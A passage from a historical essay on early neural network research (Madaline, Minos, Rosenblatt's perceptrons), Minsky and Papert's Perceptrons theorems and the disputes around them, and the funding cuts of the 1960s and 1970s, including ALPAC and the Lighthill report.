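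It is also debatable whether this was a success for neural networks. Widrow described the equalizer as "a neural net with one neuron". It has no threshold or hidden units, and its usefulness does not depend on connecting neurons together, so it is weak evidence for networks, though good evidence for the learning rule.

### Madaline, and hidden units behind a fixed vote

Widrow's group combined several Adalines into a machine called Madaline, for "many Adalines", to solve problems that a single Adaline could not. Each Adaline received the same inputs and output +1 or −1. A fixed device combined these outputs, for instance by majority vote.

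Madaline had only one layer of trainable weights, so it was still a single-layer network in the sense used here. But its Adalines were hidden units, because the training data gave only the correct result of the vote, not how each Adaline should have voted.

The group solved this by changing as little as possible. Suppose the target is +1 and five Adalines have weighted sums of 0.9, 0.4, −0.1, −0.7 and −1.2. Three of the five vote −1, so the majority is wrong. The rule adjusts only the Adaline at −0.1, whose vote is the easiest to flip because its sum is closest to zero. If four had voted −1, the rule would have adjusted the two of them closest to zero.

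Over many examples, the Adalines specialized in different parts of the problem. Two Adalines followed by an AND device can compute whether two inputs are equal, which no single unit can do. This function is XOR with the answers reversed. The group also found that a Madaline could learn about twice as many random patterns as it had weights. This is the same ratio as for one Adaline, but a Madaline can have many more weights.

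In the early 1960s, the group built a Madaline with 1,000 weights. Each weight was a "memistor", a resistor about a centimeter long whose resistance changed as electroplating added or removed metal. Memistors were a large improvement on the Mark I's motors.

William Ridgway, one of Widrow's students, found that the rule usually reached a solution if one existed. The trainer had to show the examples in random order, because a fixed order could make the weights cycle through the same values. The rule could also get stuck at weights that were better than any nearby weights but not a solution.

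The method depends on a fixed output rule. Because the device always takes a majority vote, it is clear which changes of vote would correct the answer. If the output unit also has to learn, the weight of each vote keeps changing, and the trainer has to decide whether an error came from the units' votes or from the way they were counted.

Widrow's group tried to train both layers anyway. In 1962 he reported success with a tiny network in which three Adalines fed a fourth. His procedure first looked for changes to the first three that would correct the answer, and changed the fourth only if it found none. The group tested many variants on larger networks, but none became a general rule. Widrow said in a later interview that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s he was frustrated with networks and delighted with his antennas, so he stopped working on networks.

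### Minos

The group at SRI began after Rosenblatt visited the institute around 1959, looking for engineers who could build a better adjustable weight than a motor-driven potentiometer. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain took up the problem and stored weights in magnetic cores instead. The US Army funded their larger project from April 1960.

The SRI group built its machine, Minos, without random wiring because it wanted to give the machine useful features from the start. Physiologists had recently found that cells in the visual systems of cats and frogs respond to particular features, such as lines or moving objects. In Minos, an array of 100 lenses made 100 copies of the image. Each copy passed through its own photographic mask to a photocell, which measured how much light came through. The photocells provided 100 on-off inputs to each of 66 threshold units, for a total of 6,600 weights. The units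 voted in groups of 11, and each group decided one of six outputs. As in Madaline, the votes had fixed weights.

A later version had 1,024 lenses, so that each mask could appear about ten times in different positions and orientations. If any copy of a mask matched, the corresponding input switched on. This partly addressed the obstacle that the CIA had recorded, but it needed ten times the optics to cover only ten variations.

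Few results survive, and they are not encouraging. In one test, the 100-lens version of Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 classes, each with five slides that differed only by small shifts or rotations. After training on the whole set 75 times, the machine still made about five errors per pass, or 7%. The test ended because the projector broke. The group did not test Minos on new slides, where it would probably have done worse. The group's final report listed overlapping figures as a particular difficulty.

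The researchers knew they could get a more powerful machine by training the votes as well. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that nobody had an efficient procedure for adjusting both layers at once. Rosen recalled that by the end "it was getting harder to do a little more each time." Nilsson later said he had thought that networks would be useful some day, but that the group had gone about as far as it could.

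The Army contract ended in January 1966, the same month the CIA's center listed Minos II among the promising systems. By then the SRI group was turning to symbolic AI. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, who taught the others LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They then built Shakey, a mobile robot that used a television camera and a stored model of its surroundings to plan its way around a room of large blocks. Rosen needed up to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for it, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

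SRI's move is weaker evidence about the limits of networks than it may seem. The group got its first computer for simulations in June 1964, four years into the project, and until then every new idea about networks had required new hardware. But the researchers themselves blamed both a lack of money and the lack of a training method, which the computer did not provide.

### Rosenblatt's random corrections

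Rosenblatt had tried to train hidden units before either group gave up. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, he described a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that also adjusts a perceptron's connections from the retina to the association units. The training data contain no targets for the association units, so one can say only that each should be in whatever state helps the network learn.

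He first proved that no fixed rule would always work if each unit could use only information available at its own connections. If two association units start with identical weights and receive the same signals, a fixed rule gives them the same correction every time, so they stay identical. The network can then never solve a problem that requires them to do different jobs.

Rosenblatt therefore added chance. When a response is wrong, his procedure looks at each association unit that connects to it:

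- If the unit is on and its signal pushes the response the wrong way, the procedure marks it to be turned off, with probability p₁.
- If the unit is off and its signal would help, the procedure marks it to be turned on, with probability p₂.
- If the unit is off and its signal would not help, the procedure marks it to be turned on anyway, with a smaller probability p₃. This keeps the network from permanently losing units that it may need for other patterns.

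Each marked unit then has a target of its own, and the ordinary correction rule can adjust its incoming weights.

He proved that this finds a solution with probability 1, if one exists and the weights on the response units have a limit. But the theorem doesn't limit how long training could take. He pointed out that changing every weight at random would also succeed eventually if all the weights had limits.

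Kesler simulated the procedure on small perceptrons that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. One experiment used 40 patterns but only 20 association units, so networks with fixed wiring would often have had no solution. While the wiring was fixed, networks with 4 connections to the retina per unit did better than those with 50. Learning in the first layer helped the networks with 50 connections, which overtook the others when p₁, p₂ and p₃ were 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. It made little difference to the networks with 4 connections, probably because there were too few connections to choose from.

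In the simulations, training also became unstable if the first layer changed too readily, because the changes destroyed arrangements that the second layer was still learning to use. Rosenblatt reduced the problem by correcting the response unit first and changing the first layer only if the answer was still wrong.

Rosenblatt's method resembles modern backpropagation in its name and in sending information about the error backwards from the output. However, it sends back only a direction and then chooses at random which units to change, while backpropagation calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the error.

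He also proposed a way to train the earlier layer without an error signal. Objects usually move gradually, so successive images often show the same thing. In his four-layer perceptrons, patterns that frequently followed one another came to activate the same units. After many shapes had moved across its retina, a network could treat a new shape in two positions as the same. This addressed the perceptron's worst weakness, its failure to recognize a pattern that had moved.

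Critics doubted that the weights in such a network would settle if the images arrived in random order. At Rosenblatt's request, the mathematician Harry Kesten proved in 1963 that the weights would very probably stay close to the values predicted by the theory, as long as each image changed them only slightly. The proof did not show that the network would be good at recognizing anything.

### Tobermory

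Rosenblatt's next large machine, the Tobermory perceptron, was for speech. *System and Circuit Designs for the Tobermory Perceptron* (Nagy, 1963) explains that it was named after an eavesdropping, talking cat in a story by Saki. The machine sent sound from a microphone or tape through 45 filters, each tuned to a different pitch. Forty circuits then compared the signal strengths of chosen pairs of filters. Each circuit had two outputs, one for each direction of difference, and a chain of 20 delays stored the recent history of each output. This produced a pattern of 1,600 on-off signals covering up to two seconds of sound.

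These signals fed 1,000 association units, each with an adjustable connection to each of the 12 response units. That made 12,000 weights, compared with 512 in the Mark I. In principle, 12 on-off responses allow 4,096 different answers, enough for a fair-sized vocabulary.

Tobermory had four layers of units but learned only the last layer of weights. The engineers set the filters and delays and chose which signals each association unit received by plugging in wires. To handle differences in loudness, they designed the circuits to compare the logarithms of the filter outputs. The circuits therefore responded to the ratio between two strengths, which stays the same when a speaker talks louder or moves closer to the microphone. This served the same purpose for sound as the standardization that the CIA needed for photographs. Nagy's report describes the design and lists words, music, accents and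 individual speakers as things to try, but it contains no recognition results.

### Why threshold units resist training in layers

Widrow's group, SRI and Rosenblatt all had trouble training more than one layer, partly because their units used a threshold. A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at one value of its sum and is flat everywhere else. A small change to an early weight therefore usually leaves the network's output the same, so there is no way to tell from the output whether the change helped.

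In this example, a hidden unit has two active inputs, with weights w₁ and 0.3, and a threshold of 1. It feeds an output unit through a weight of 2, and that unit also has a threshold of 1. The target output is 1. The last column of the table shows the same network with gradual units, whose output is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs minus its threshold.

| w₁ | Hidden unit's sum | Output with threshold units | Output with gradual units |
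| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.488 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.512 |

With threshold units, raising w₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 is a step in the right direction, but the answer is still just as wrong, and lowering w₁ to 0.3 would look no worse. With units whose output changes gradually, each step in the right direction brings the output slightly closer to the target, so the trainer can tell which way to change the weight and how much each change helps.

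Larger steps are only a partial solution. If the output unit needs two hidden units to switch on together, switching on either one alone leaves the answer wrong, so each change looks useless by itself. A step large enough to flip a hidden unit can also spoil its response to other patterns.

The jump is not a problem when only one layer learns, because the target shows whether the sum was too high or too low. Rosenblatt could get a rough direction for a hidden unit from the sign of its outgoing weight, but he could not tell from this how much changing each unit would help. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, this method might indicate that hundreds should switch on, and he had to choose among them at random.

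Removing the threshold, as Widrow did in his filters, does not work for hidden units. If a hidden unit outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and the next unit multiplies that by 3, the result is 6x₁ + 3x₂, which one unit could have computed directly. A useful hidden unit therefore needs a response that is nonlinear but continuous.

Thresholds made it difficult, but not impossible, to train several layers. Widrow and Lehr describe a 1987 rule that extends the Madaline method to train several layers of threshold units. But it came 25 years after Widrow's first attempts, and after other researchers had made backpropagation widely known.

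By 1963, Rosenblatt's group had used a neuron whose output changed gradually, because Kesten's proof did not allow the output to jump. Rosenblatt welcomed the change in an editor's note, arguing that real neurons also become active gradually. In that paper, Kesten used the gradual neuron only to prove that the weights would behave as predicted, not to work out which way to move a weight in an early layer after a mistake.

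## 1961-1971: Minsky and Papert's critique and Rosenblatt's loss of support

By the mid-1960s, nobody had a reliable way to train more than one layer of weights. In the best-known account of what happened next, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ended the field. An online university course chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, still gives a version of this account, in which the book's theorems were correct but AI researchers read too much into them and almost completely abandoned neural networks for over a decade.

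To judge whether Minsky and Papert's book drove researchers out of the field and led to Rosenblatt's loss of funding, we need to know what they proved, whether researchers were still in the field when the book came out, and when his funding ran short.

### The order of a predicate

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines with fixed association units and one layer of adjustable weights, like Rosenblatt's simplest perceptron. They asked which yes-or-no questions about a picture, which they called predicates, such a machine could answer with some choice of weights.

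If the association units can compute anything, a perceptron can trivially compute any predicate, because one unit could do the whole computation and pass the result to the output. Minsky and Papert thought a parallel machine was interesting only if each unit did something simple, so they limited how much of the retina each unit could depend on. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of retinal points that any of its association units depends on. The order of a predicate is the lowest order among the perceptrons that compute it.

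Convexity, for example, has an order of at most three, however large the retina. A figure is not convex if a white point lies on the straight line between two black ones. A perceptron can have one unit for each set of three points in a line, which fires when the middle point is white and the outer two are black. Every unit has a weight of −1, and the perceptron outputs yes only if none of them fires.

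### Parity

The parity predicate is true when the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that its order equals the number of points on the retina, so a perceptron that computes it needs at least one association unit connected to every point. The Mark I had 400 points, and none of its association units could be connected to more than about a tenth of them.

For the proof, suppose that a perceptron of order k computes parity on a retina of n points.

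1. Rewrite every unit in terms of masks. A mask is a unit that fires when all the points in some set are active. Any unit that sees at most k points gives the same output as a weighted sum of masks of at most k points. A unit that fires when exactly one of two points is active, for example, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where x₁x₂ is the mask for both points.
2. Average over all permutations, meaning every way of shuffling the points of the retina. Shuffling does not change how many points are active. The weighted sum therefore stays on the correct side of the threshold after every shuffle, and so does the average of all these sums. In the average, masks of the same size have the same weight, so only the number m of active points matters.
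3. With m active points, m(m − 1)/2 masks of size two fire. In general, the number of masks of size j that fire is a polynomial in m of degree j. The averaged sum is therefore a polynomial of degree at most k.
4. This polynomial must be at or below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, at or below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n. (Raising the threshold very slightly removes any exact ties.) The polynomial therefore crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k is at least n.

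With two points this is the XOR result again, since a straight line cannot rise past a level and then come back down.

Some solutions that exist in theory are also impractical. If the units are masks, the natural solution for parity gives each single point a weight of 1, each pair −2, each triplet 4, and so on. With 20 points, the largest weight is about half a million times the smallest. Minsky and Papert thought that beyond about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store the range of weights that some predicates need. This was a problem for machines that stored a weight as the position of a potentiometer.

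Minsky and Papert made a similar complaint about the convergence theorem. It guarantees that a perceptron will eventually find the right weights if they exist, but so would a machine that tried every possible setting in turn. The perceptron's advantage depends on how much faster it is, and they showed that for some geometric problems its learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the retina.

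### Connectedness

Few people needed a machine to compute parity, but detecting whether a figure is in one piece was more useful. A machine that cannot do this will have trouble separating an object from its background, one of the two problems that had baffled Rosenblatt most.

Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons in which each unit takes input from only a small region of the retina. They used four figures to prove that no such perceptron can recognize whether a figure is connected. Each of the four has three long horizontal lines, one above the other, and at each end a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one.

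| Figure | Left stroke joins the middle line to | Right stroke joins the middle line to | Pieces | Weighted sum must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Top | Top | 2 | At or below θ |
| B | Bottom | Top | 1 | Above θ |
| C | Top | Bottom | 1 | Above θ |
| D | Bottom | Bottom | 2 | At or below θ |

If the lines are long enough, no unit receives input from both ends. Moving the left stroke then changes the weighted sum by the same amount wherever the right stroke is, so the sums satisfy D = B + C − A. Since B and C are above θ and A is not, D must also be above θ. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies figure D as being in one piece.

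Letting each unit take its points from anywhere on the retina helps only a little. The order of connectedness still grows with the size of the retina, and on a retina of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron would need units that each take input from many hundreds of points. There are so many possible units of this size that a random selection would be very unlikely to include the ones needed.

A conventional program can solve the problem easily. It marks one black point, then all its black neighbors, then their black neighbors, until it finds no more. Any black point still unmarked belongs to a separate piece. Minsky and Papert were surprised at how little memory the task needed on a serial computer, which does one step at a time.

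Some of their results were favorable to perceptrons. For example, a perceptron can use very simple units, each depending on at most four points, to calculate the number of pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. On a grid where points count as neighbors if they are side by side or one above the other, it adds 1 for each black point, subtracts 1 for each pair of black neighbors, and adds 1 for each two-by-two block of black points. If none of the figures has a hole, the sum is the number of pieces, so a perceptron can easily tell whether a figure is connected.

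The method fails if figures can have holes, because a ring with a dot beside it has two pieces and one hole, which gives 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a single dot. Minsky and Papert proved that, among the properties that stay the same when a figure is stretched or bent, only those that depend on this number alone have an order that stays fixed as the retina grows.

### What the theorems leave open

These proofs concern what a machine can represent, not what it can learn. They apply when each fixed association unit takes input from few points and a single layer of weights combines the units' outputs. Without those restrictions, parity is no longer hard to represent.

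A network with 400 hidden threshold units can compute parity on the Mark I's retina if every hidden unit is connected to all 400 points. The first unit fires when at least one point is active, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds their signals with alternating weights of +1 and −1, so the sum is 1 when an odd number of points are active and 0 when the number is even. If five points are active, for example, the first five units fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

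A deeper network doesn't even need units connected to the whole retina. A small XOR network can compare two points, another can compare two of those results, and so on. Nine levels of these networks cover 400 points, and no unit has more than two inputs.

Minsky and Papert knew about networks in which threshold units feed another threshold unit, and called them Gamba perceptrons. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972), they wrote that virtually nothing was known about what these machines could compute, but they believed that such a machine "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". The network with 400 hidden units shows that this is false for parity, though they may have been thinking of other patterns.

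Neither of these networks learns its weights; someone who already understands parity has to choose them. The book contains very little about how a multilayer network might find them. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that any of the simple perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, carried over to machines with many layers. They reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They added that somebody might yet discover a powerful convergence theorem.

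This was a reasonable summary of the previous ten years, in which Widrow, the SRI group and Rosenblatt had all failed to find an efficient method. But it was wrong as a forecast, and no theorem in the book supports it. The proofs about parity and connectedness do not cover multilayer learning, though the book's tone made it easier for readers to think they did. The introduction dismisses most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value".

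In the same introduction, Minsky and Papert denied that they opposed machines that learn. They argued that fast learning needs a good deal of structure to start from. Their example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which adjusted the weights on features suited to the game. They expected little from a randomly wired machine that had to learn a difficult task from nothing.

### The dispute before 1969

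Minsky had worked on neural networks before Rosenblatt, building a learning machine called SNARC in 1951, but he later turned to symbolic AI. The two had both attended the Bronx High School of Science, and by the late 1950s they were arguing in public at conferences. Minsky at first did not believe the convergence theorem. When it turned out to be correct, he began to worry about what a perceptron could not do.

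Minsky published his main objections eight years before *Perceptrons*. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he wrote that randomly wired networks could probably never recognize "the class of figures having two separated parts", and that they could not recognize a shape in a new size or position unless something standardized the image first. Rosenblatt described much the same weaknesses in simple perceptrons in his own 1962 book, where he called Minsky's survey an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition".

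Papert came to MIT in 1963 from Geneva, where he had worked with the psychologist Jean Piaget. He and Minsky soon decided to work out the limits of perceptrons properly. This took them until 1969, partly because a conjecture that seemed obvious could take years to prove or disprove.

Few neural network researchers remained when Minsky and Papert's book appeared in 1969. Of the three main groups, only Rosenblatt's was still working on neural networks. Widrow had turned to filters and antennas in the mid-1960s, and SRI's work on Minos had ended with its Army contract in January 1966, so the book cannot have caused either group to leave the field.

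The book's arguments may have contributed to the perceptron's loss of support even before it was published in 1969. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his doctoral thesis, *Historical sociology of neural network research* (1991). He found that early neural network researchers already knew many of Minsky's points by the mid-1960s and that these had affected the field. Minsky had visited SRI as a consultant a couple of times, and Charles Rosen, who led the group there, recalled that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen also suspected that Minsky resented an upstart who was winning fame in a field that Minsky had abandoned for lack of success.

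Rosen's guess about Minsky's feelings is weak evidence. Rosen's own experience with ARPA is more useful. In the mid-1960s he had trouble persuading the agency to fund a robot, partly because his group had worked on perceptrons, so such work already counted against people before Minsky and Papert's book came out.

### Replies to the book

David Block, a mathematician at Cornell who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970. He objected that a perceptron enthusiast would not consider the simple perceptron typical. Researchers had studied it first because it showed that even the simplest adaptive network could improve. Block cheerfully admitted that no existing perceptron could "even begin to compete with a mouse", but he thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken a starting point for the finished design. He pointed to work on networks with several layers and feedback, which he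 thought promising once the mathematical tools to analyze them became available.

Block also questioned whether the hard problems mattered. People cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, and hardly anyone can tell which is which by looking. Block argued that since Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception, he did not need a machine that did better than people.

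This is a good reply on parity but a less convincing one on connectedness, because people constantly separate objects from their backgrounds in scenes much simpler than those spirals, and Rosenblatt had no mechanism for this. It also doesn't help the perceptron as a machine for interpreting photographs, which is how Murray and the CIA had tried to use it.

Widrow told Olazaran that he thought the book was good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant". By his account, Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything, while his own group was working with much more sophisticated networks. He was right that the theorems did not cover a Madaline, whose hidden units each received every input. But his group had already given up on training both layers of a Madaline, which fit the remark about sterility quite well.

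### Later accounts of what the book did

Minsky encouraged the idea that the book had ended the field. He told the writer Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He thought it had been too good, because it proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. He later told Olazaran that there had been maybe thousands of projects in the early 1960s, but the book's own estimate is perhaps a hundred groups, large and small. Minsky may have remembered the field as larger than it was, and so exaggerated the book's effect.

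Papert gave a different account in *One AI or Many?* (1988), after neural networks had come back into fashion. He retold the history as the story of Snow White. Neural networks are the princess, symbolic AI is her jealous sister, and ARPA is the rich lord whose money the sister wants for herself. Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill the princess, who come back with the heart of a pig instead of hers.

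Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind the research. He wrote that he and Minsky were motivated partly by the money and effort being wasted on misleading attempts to apply neural networks, but mostly by more fundamental concerns, such as how to balance romanticism and rigor in a young science. They had wanted to know which tasks a perceptron was good for, and more than half of the book was about things it could do. Papert blamed the verdict against all neural networks on a habit within AI of looking for one mechanism that explains everything. In such a culture, he argued, understanding a mechanism's limits could be enough to have it rejected.

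The convexity and piece-counting results support his claim that the book was about more than failure. But his explanation leaves out how Minsky and Papert contributed to the verdict. In their 1972 progress report, they wrote that they expected little from networks with a hidden layer, and in 1981 Minsky was still taking credit for stopping the research. Stephen Grossberg, a neural network theorist, recalled "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from both men. Grossberg had his own work to defend, but he taught at MIT, where they worked, from 1967 to 1975.

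Papert had not changed his mind about the networks either. He described one from the 1980s that needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn XOR, and warned that nobody had shown such networks would still work at a realistic size. He also said that the influential new demonstrations could have run on the computers of 1970 "with ease". If so, slow computers do not explain why nobody produced those demonstrations in the 1970s.

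Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the winners had written this history. He argued that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and authority, led researchers to read the proofs as showing that neural networks had no future. On this view, the evidence came to look decisive only after symbolic AI had won, and was not what forced the field to give up on neural networks.

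His account fits a 1976 paper in which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses about intelligence as evidence for the symbolic approach. But competing hypotheses are likely to be scarce when most of the funding goes to one approach.

Olazaran argues persuasively that no theorem justified the leap from simple perceptrons to all neural networks. He is less persuasive when he treats the dispute over multilayer networks as mainly a contest of rhetoric and allies. His own interviews show that researchers on the losing side had spent years looking for a good training method without finding one, so a sponsor could see that the work had stalled without misreading *Perceptrons*.

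Symbolic AI also had better results. Minsky and Papert described a 1964 program by Thomas Evans that did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on a kind of geometric analogy problem from intelligence tests. Another program, by Adolfo Guzman, separated overlapping objects in drawings of blocks by classifying the corners and using them to work out which regions belonged to the same object. Both programs were narrow, Evans's did not improve with experience, and Guzman's got many scenes wrong. But Guzman's program partly solved the problem of separating overlapping objects, on which Rosenblatt had made almost no progress.

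### Rosenblatt's money

ONR was Rosenblatt's main sponsor, and perhaps his only one for perceptrons. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. He said Rosenblatt never got the money he needed from ONR, and failed to get it from ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt was doing traditional science and did not offer a large practical payoff. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* came out.

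Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's Division of Biological Sciences, remembered larger sums. At a tribute in July 1971, he said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants". He said that very little was left in Rosenblatt's last few months, and blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research funding from 1970.

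The two accounts differ by a factor of at least four if O'Brien meant $200,000 or more. He may have added up several grants, since Rosenblatt also ran experiments on whether memories could pass from one rat to another. Denicoff was recalling the usual size of an ONR grant from some twenty years earlier, and O'Brien was speaking at a memorial. Without the grant records, neither figure is reliable.

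Denicoff and O'Brien may both be right about the timing. Rosenblatt could have failed to win a large expansion in the mid-1960s, as Denicoff said, and then lost most of his existing support after 1969, as O'Brien said. Minsky and Papert's book could have contributed to the later loss, but neither man mentioned it as a cause.

Marshall Yovits of ONR thought more money would not have helped. He told Olazaran that a large machine would have been "pointless" because the technology to build it properly did not yet exist. Rosenblatt's device had worked in a simple way, and investigators were losing interest because it did not seem to have a future. Denicoff thought that any research program makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, and that scientists always say they need just one more year and one more million dollars.

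ONR had declined to pay for a large machine, so both men had some reason to think the machine would have failed. But Rosenblatt's former student George Nagy gives their view some support. In *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (2011), he recalled that most of the ONR money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations on general-purpose computers. He also found no indication that Rosenblatt had ever considered gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest and later made multilayer training practical.

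A larger Tobermory would therefore probably have had the same trouble. Money for computer time and more researchers might have helped more, since somebody might then have tried other training methods. ARPA was giving that kind of support to the laboratories working on symbolic AI.

Rosenblatt instead kept expanding his hardware. According to O'Brien, Tobermory filled a large room, and Rosenblatt now wanted it to see and speak as well as hear. If a mouse ran across the room, the machine was supposed to say that it saw a white object with a long tail, that the object was squeaking, and that it must be a mouse.

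Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on Chesapeake Bay in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Block's review remained the main public reply to Minsky and Papert from Rosenblatt's group.

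## 1966-1993: cuts to AI funding and the dispute over AI winters

Symbolic AI received most of the money that Rosenblatt failed to get, but its sponsors lost patience too. US agencies stopped funding most machine translation after 1966, and Britain and ARPA reduced their support for AI research in the 1970s. In the late 1980s, a new industry of rule-based software collapsed. Histories often call these events "AI winters", periods when disappointed expectations reduce both funding for AI and interest in it.

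These cuts cannot explain why neural networks lost support in the 1960s. Two of the three main neural network groups had given up on networks by 1966, before any of the cuts took effect, and the cuts mainly affected the perceptron's rivals. Many of the same histories still count the perceptron's decline as part of the first winter.

### Machine translation

In 1958 newspapers expected the perceptron to translate speech instantly. Other researchers were already trying to translate written Russian into English with dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, an approach much closer to symbolic AI than to the perceptron. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation supported this work for about a decade because they wanted to read Soviet science. In 1964 they also paid for the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the work.

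ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reproduces four programs' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One program translated the Russian name for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". Another listed "onion/bow" among the plants in the experiment because the Russian word can mean either and the program had no way to select the right meaning.

The committee also cited a test in which people read the same documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, and in machine output corrected by an editor. The table compares the two machine versions with the human translation.

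| Subject | Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | Raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics | Edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing also removed most of the savings. The Air Force spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation, while outside translators charged $33. The government's own translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts thought its translations were better. The service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators.

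ALPAC saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, but it did not want all the research to stop. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the use of computers to study language. That was more than the government had spent on machine translation and related subjects, which averaged about $2 million a year over ten years.

The historian John Hutchins wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that the 1966 ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. He also thought the committee had been unfair in places. It compared programs that had to handle any scientific text, some still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration built for a few selected sentences. It also considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, and ignored those of international business. He estimated that the US had actually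 spent closer to $12 or $13 million on machine translation research.

Machine translation research was shrinking before the ALPAC report. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended in 1962, and Harvard's had ended in 1964. Others continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects.

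Hutchins agreed with ALPAC that the machine translations were poor. The sponsors had paid for a practical service and could get a better one from human translators for less. That is a good reason to stop buying a product, but it is little evidence of whether the research would eventually succeed.

### ARPA and military relevance

ARPA was a more forgiving sponsor in the 1960s. The historian Thomas Haigh, in the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), wrote that the agency funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review or requiring them to promise specific results. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford.

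In the defense authorization for fiscal 1970, Congress included the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research that had no direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. A year later Congress replaced this with a weaker rule that required only a potential relationship, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. Haigh dates an explicit ban on ARPA work without direct military relevance to 1973, and links it to the agency's new name, DARPA, which added a D for Defense.

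The strictest wording had lapsed several years before the cuts that people usually blame on it. The laws probably mattered more for their effect on DARPA's managers than for their exact terms. The managers now asked for a clearer military purpose and attached more conditions to their money. The National Science Foundation took over more of the responsibility for basic research.

Some of the managers were also tired of being disappointed. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, told the writer Daniel Crevier that his colleagues had promised DARPA too much and delivered much less. They felt they could not offer less in the next proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more". Moravec said people at DARPA talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2-million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

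In 1971 DARPA began a five-year program to recognize speech with a limited vocabulary. The program met most of its goals but still disappointed DARPA. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the goals, largely because its designers had built in detailed knowledge of what a speaker might say. DARPA had hoped for a system that could take orders from a pilot, and HARPY was of little use for that because it depended on expected sentences.

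### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the decision about AI funding became linked to a dispute at the University of Edinburgh. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how members of Donald Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception quarrelled over administration and access to computers. The psychologist Richard Gregory left in 1970, and the university considered moving the group led by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, into a separate department. Meanwhile, Edinburgh was asking for an expensive American computer.

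The Science Research Council, which had helped pay for Michie's department, asked Sir James Lighthill, a leading expert on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view of AI. The council published his survey with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided AI research into three categories by purpose. Some researchers wanted to automate practical jobs, such as reading print, and he thought their work should compete with conventional engineering. Others used computers to model the brain and mind, and he thought their work should be judged by the standards of biology and psychology. Both groups had achieved something, though less than they had hoped. He called everything in between "building robots", including programs that played games or moved toy blocks. He thought this work was worth funding only if it helped the other two groups, and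 it had helped them so little that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

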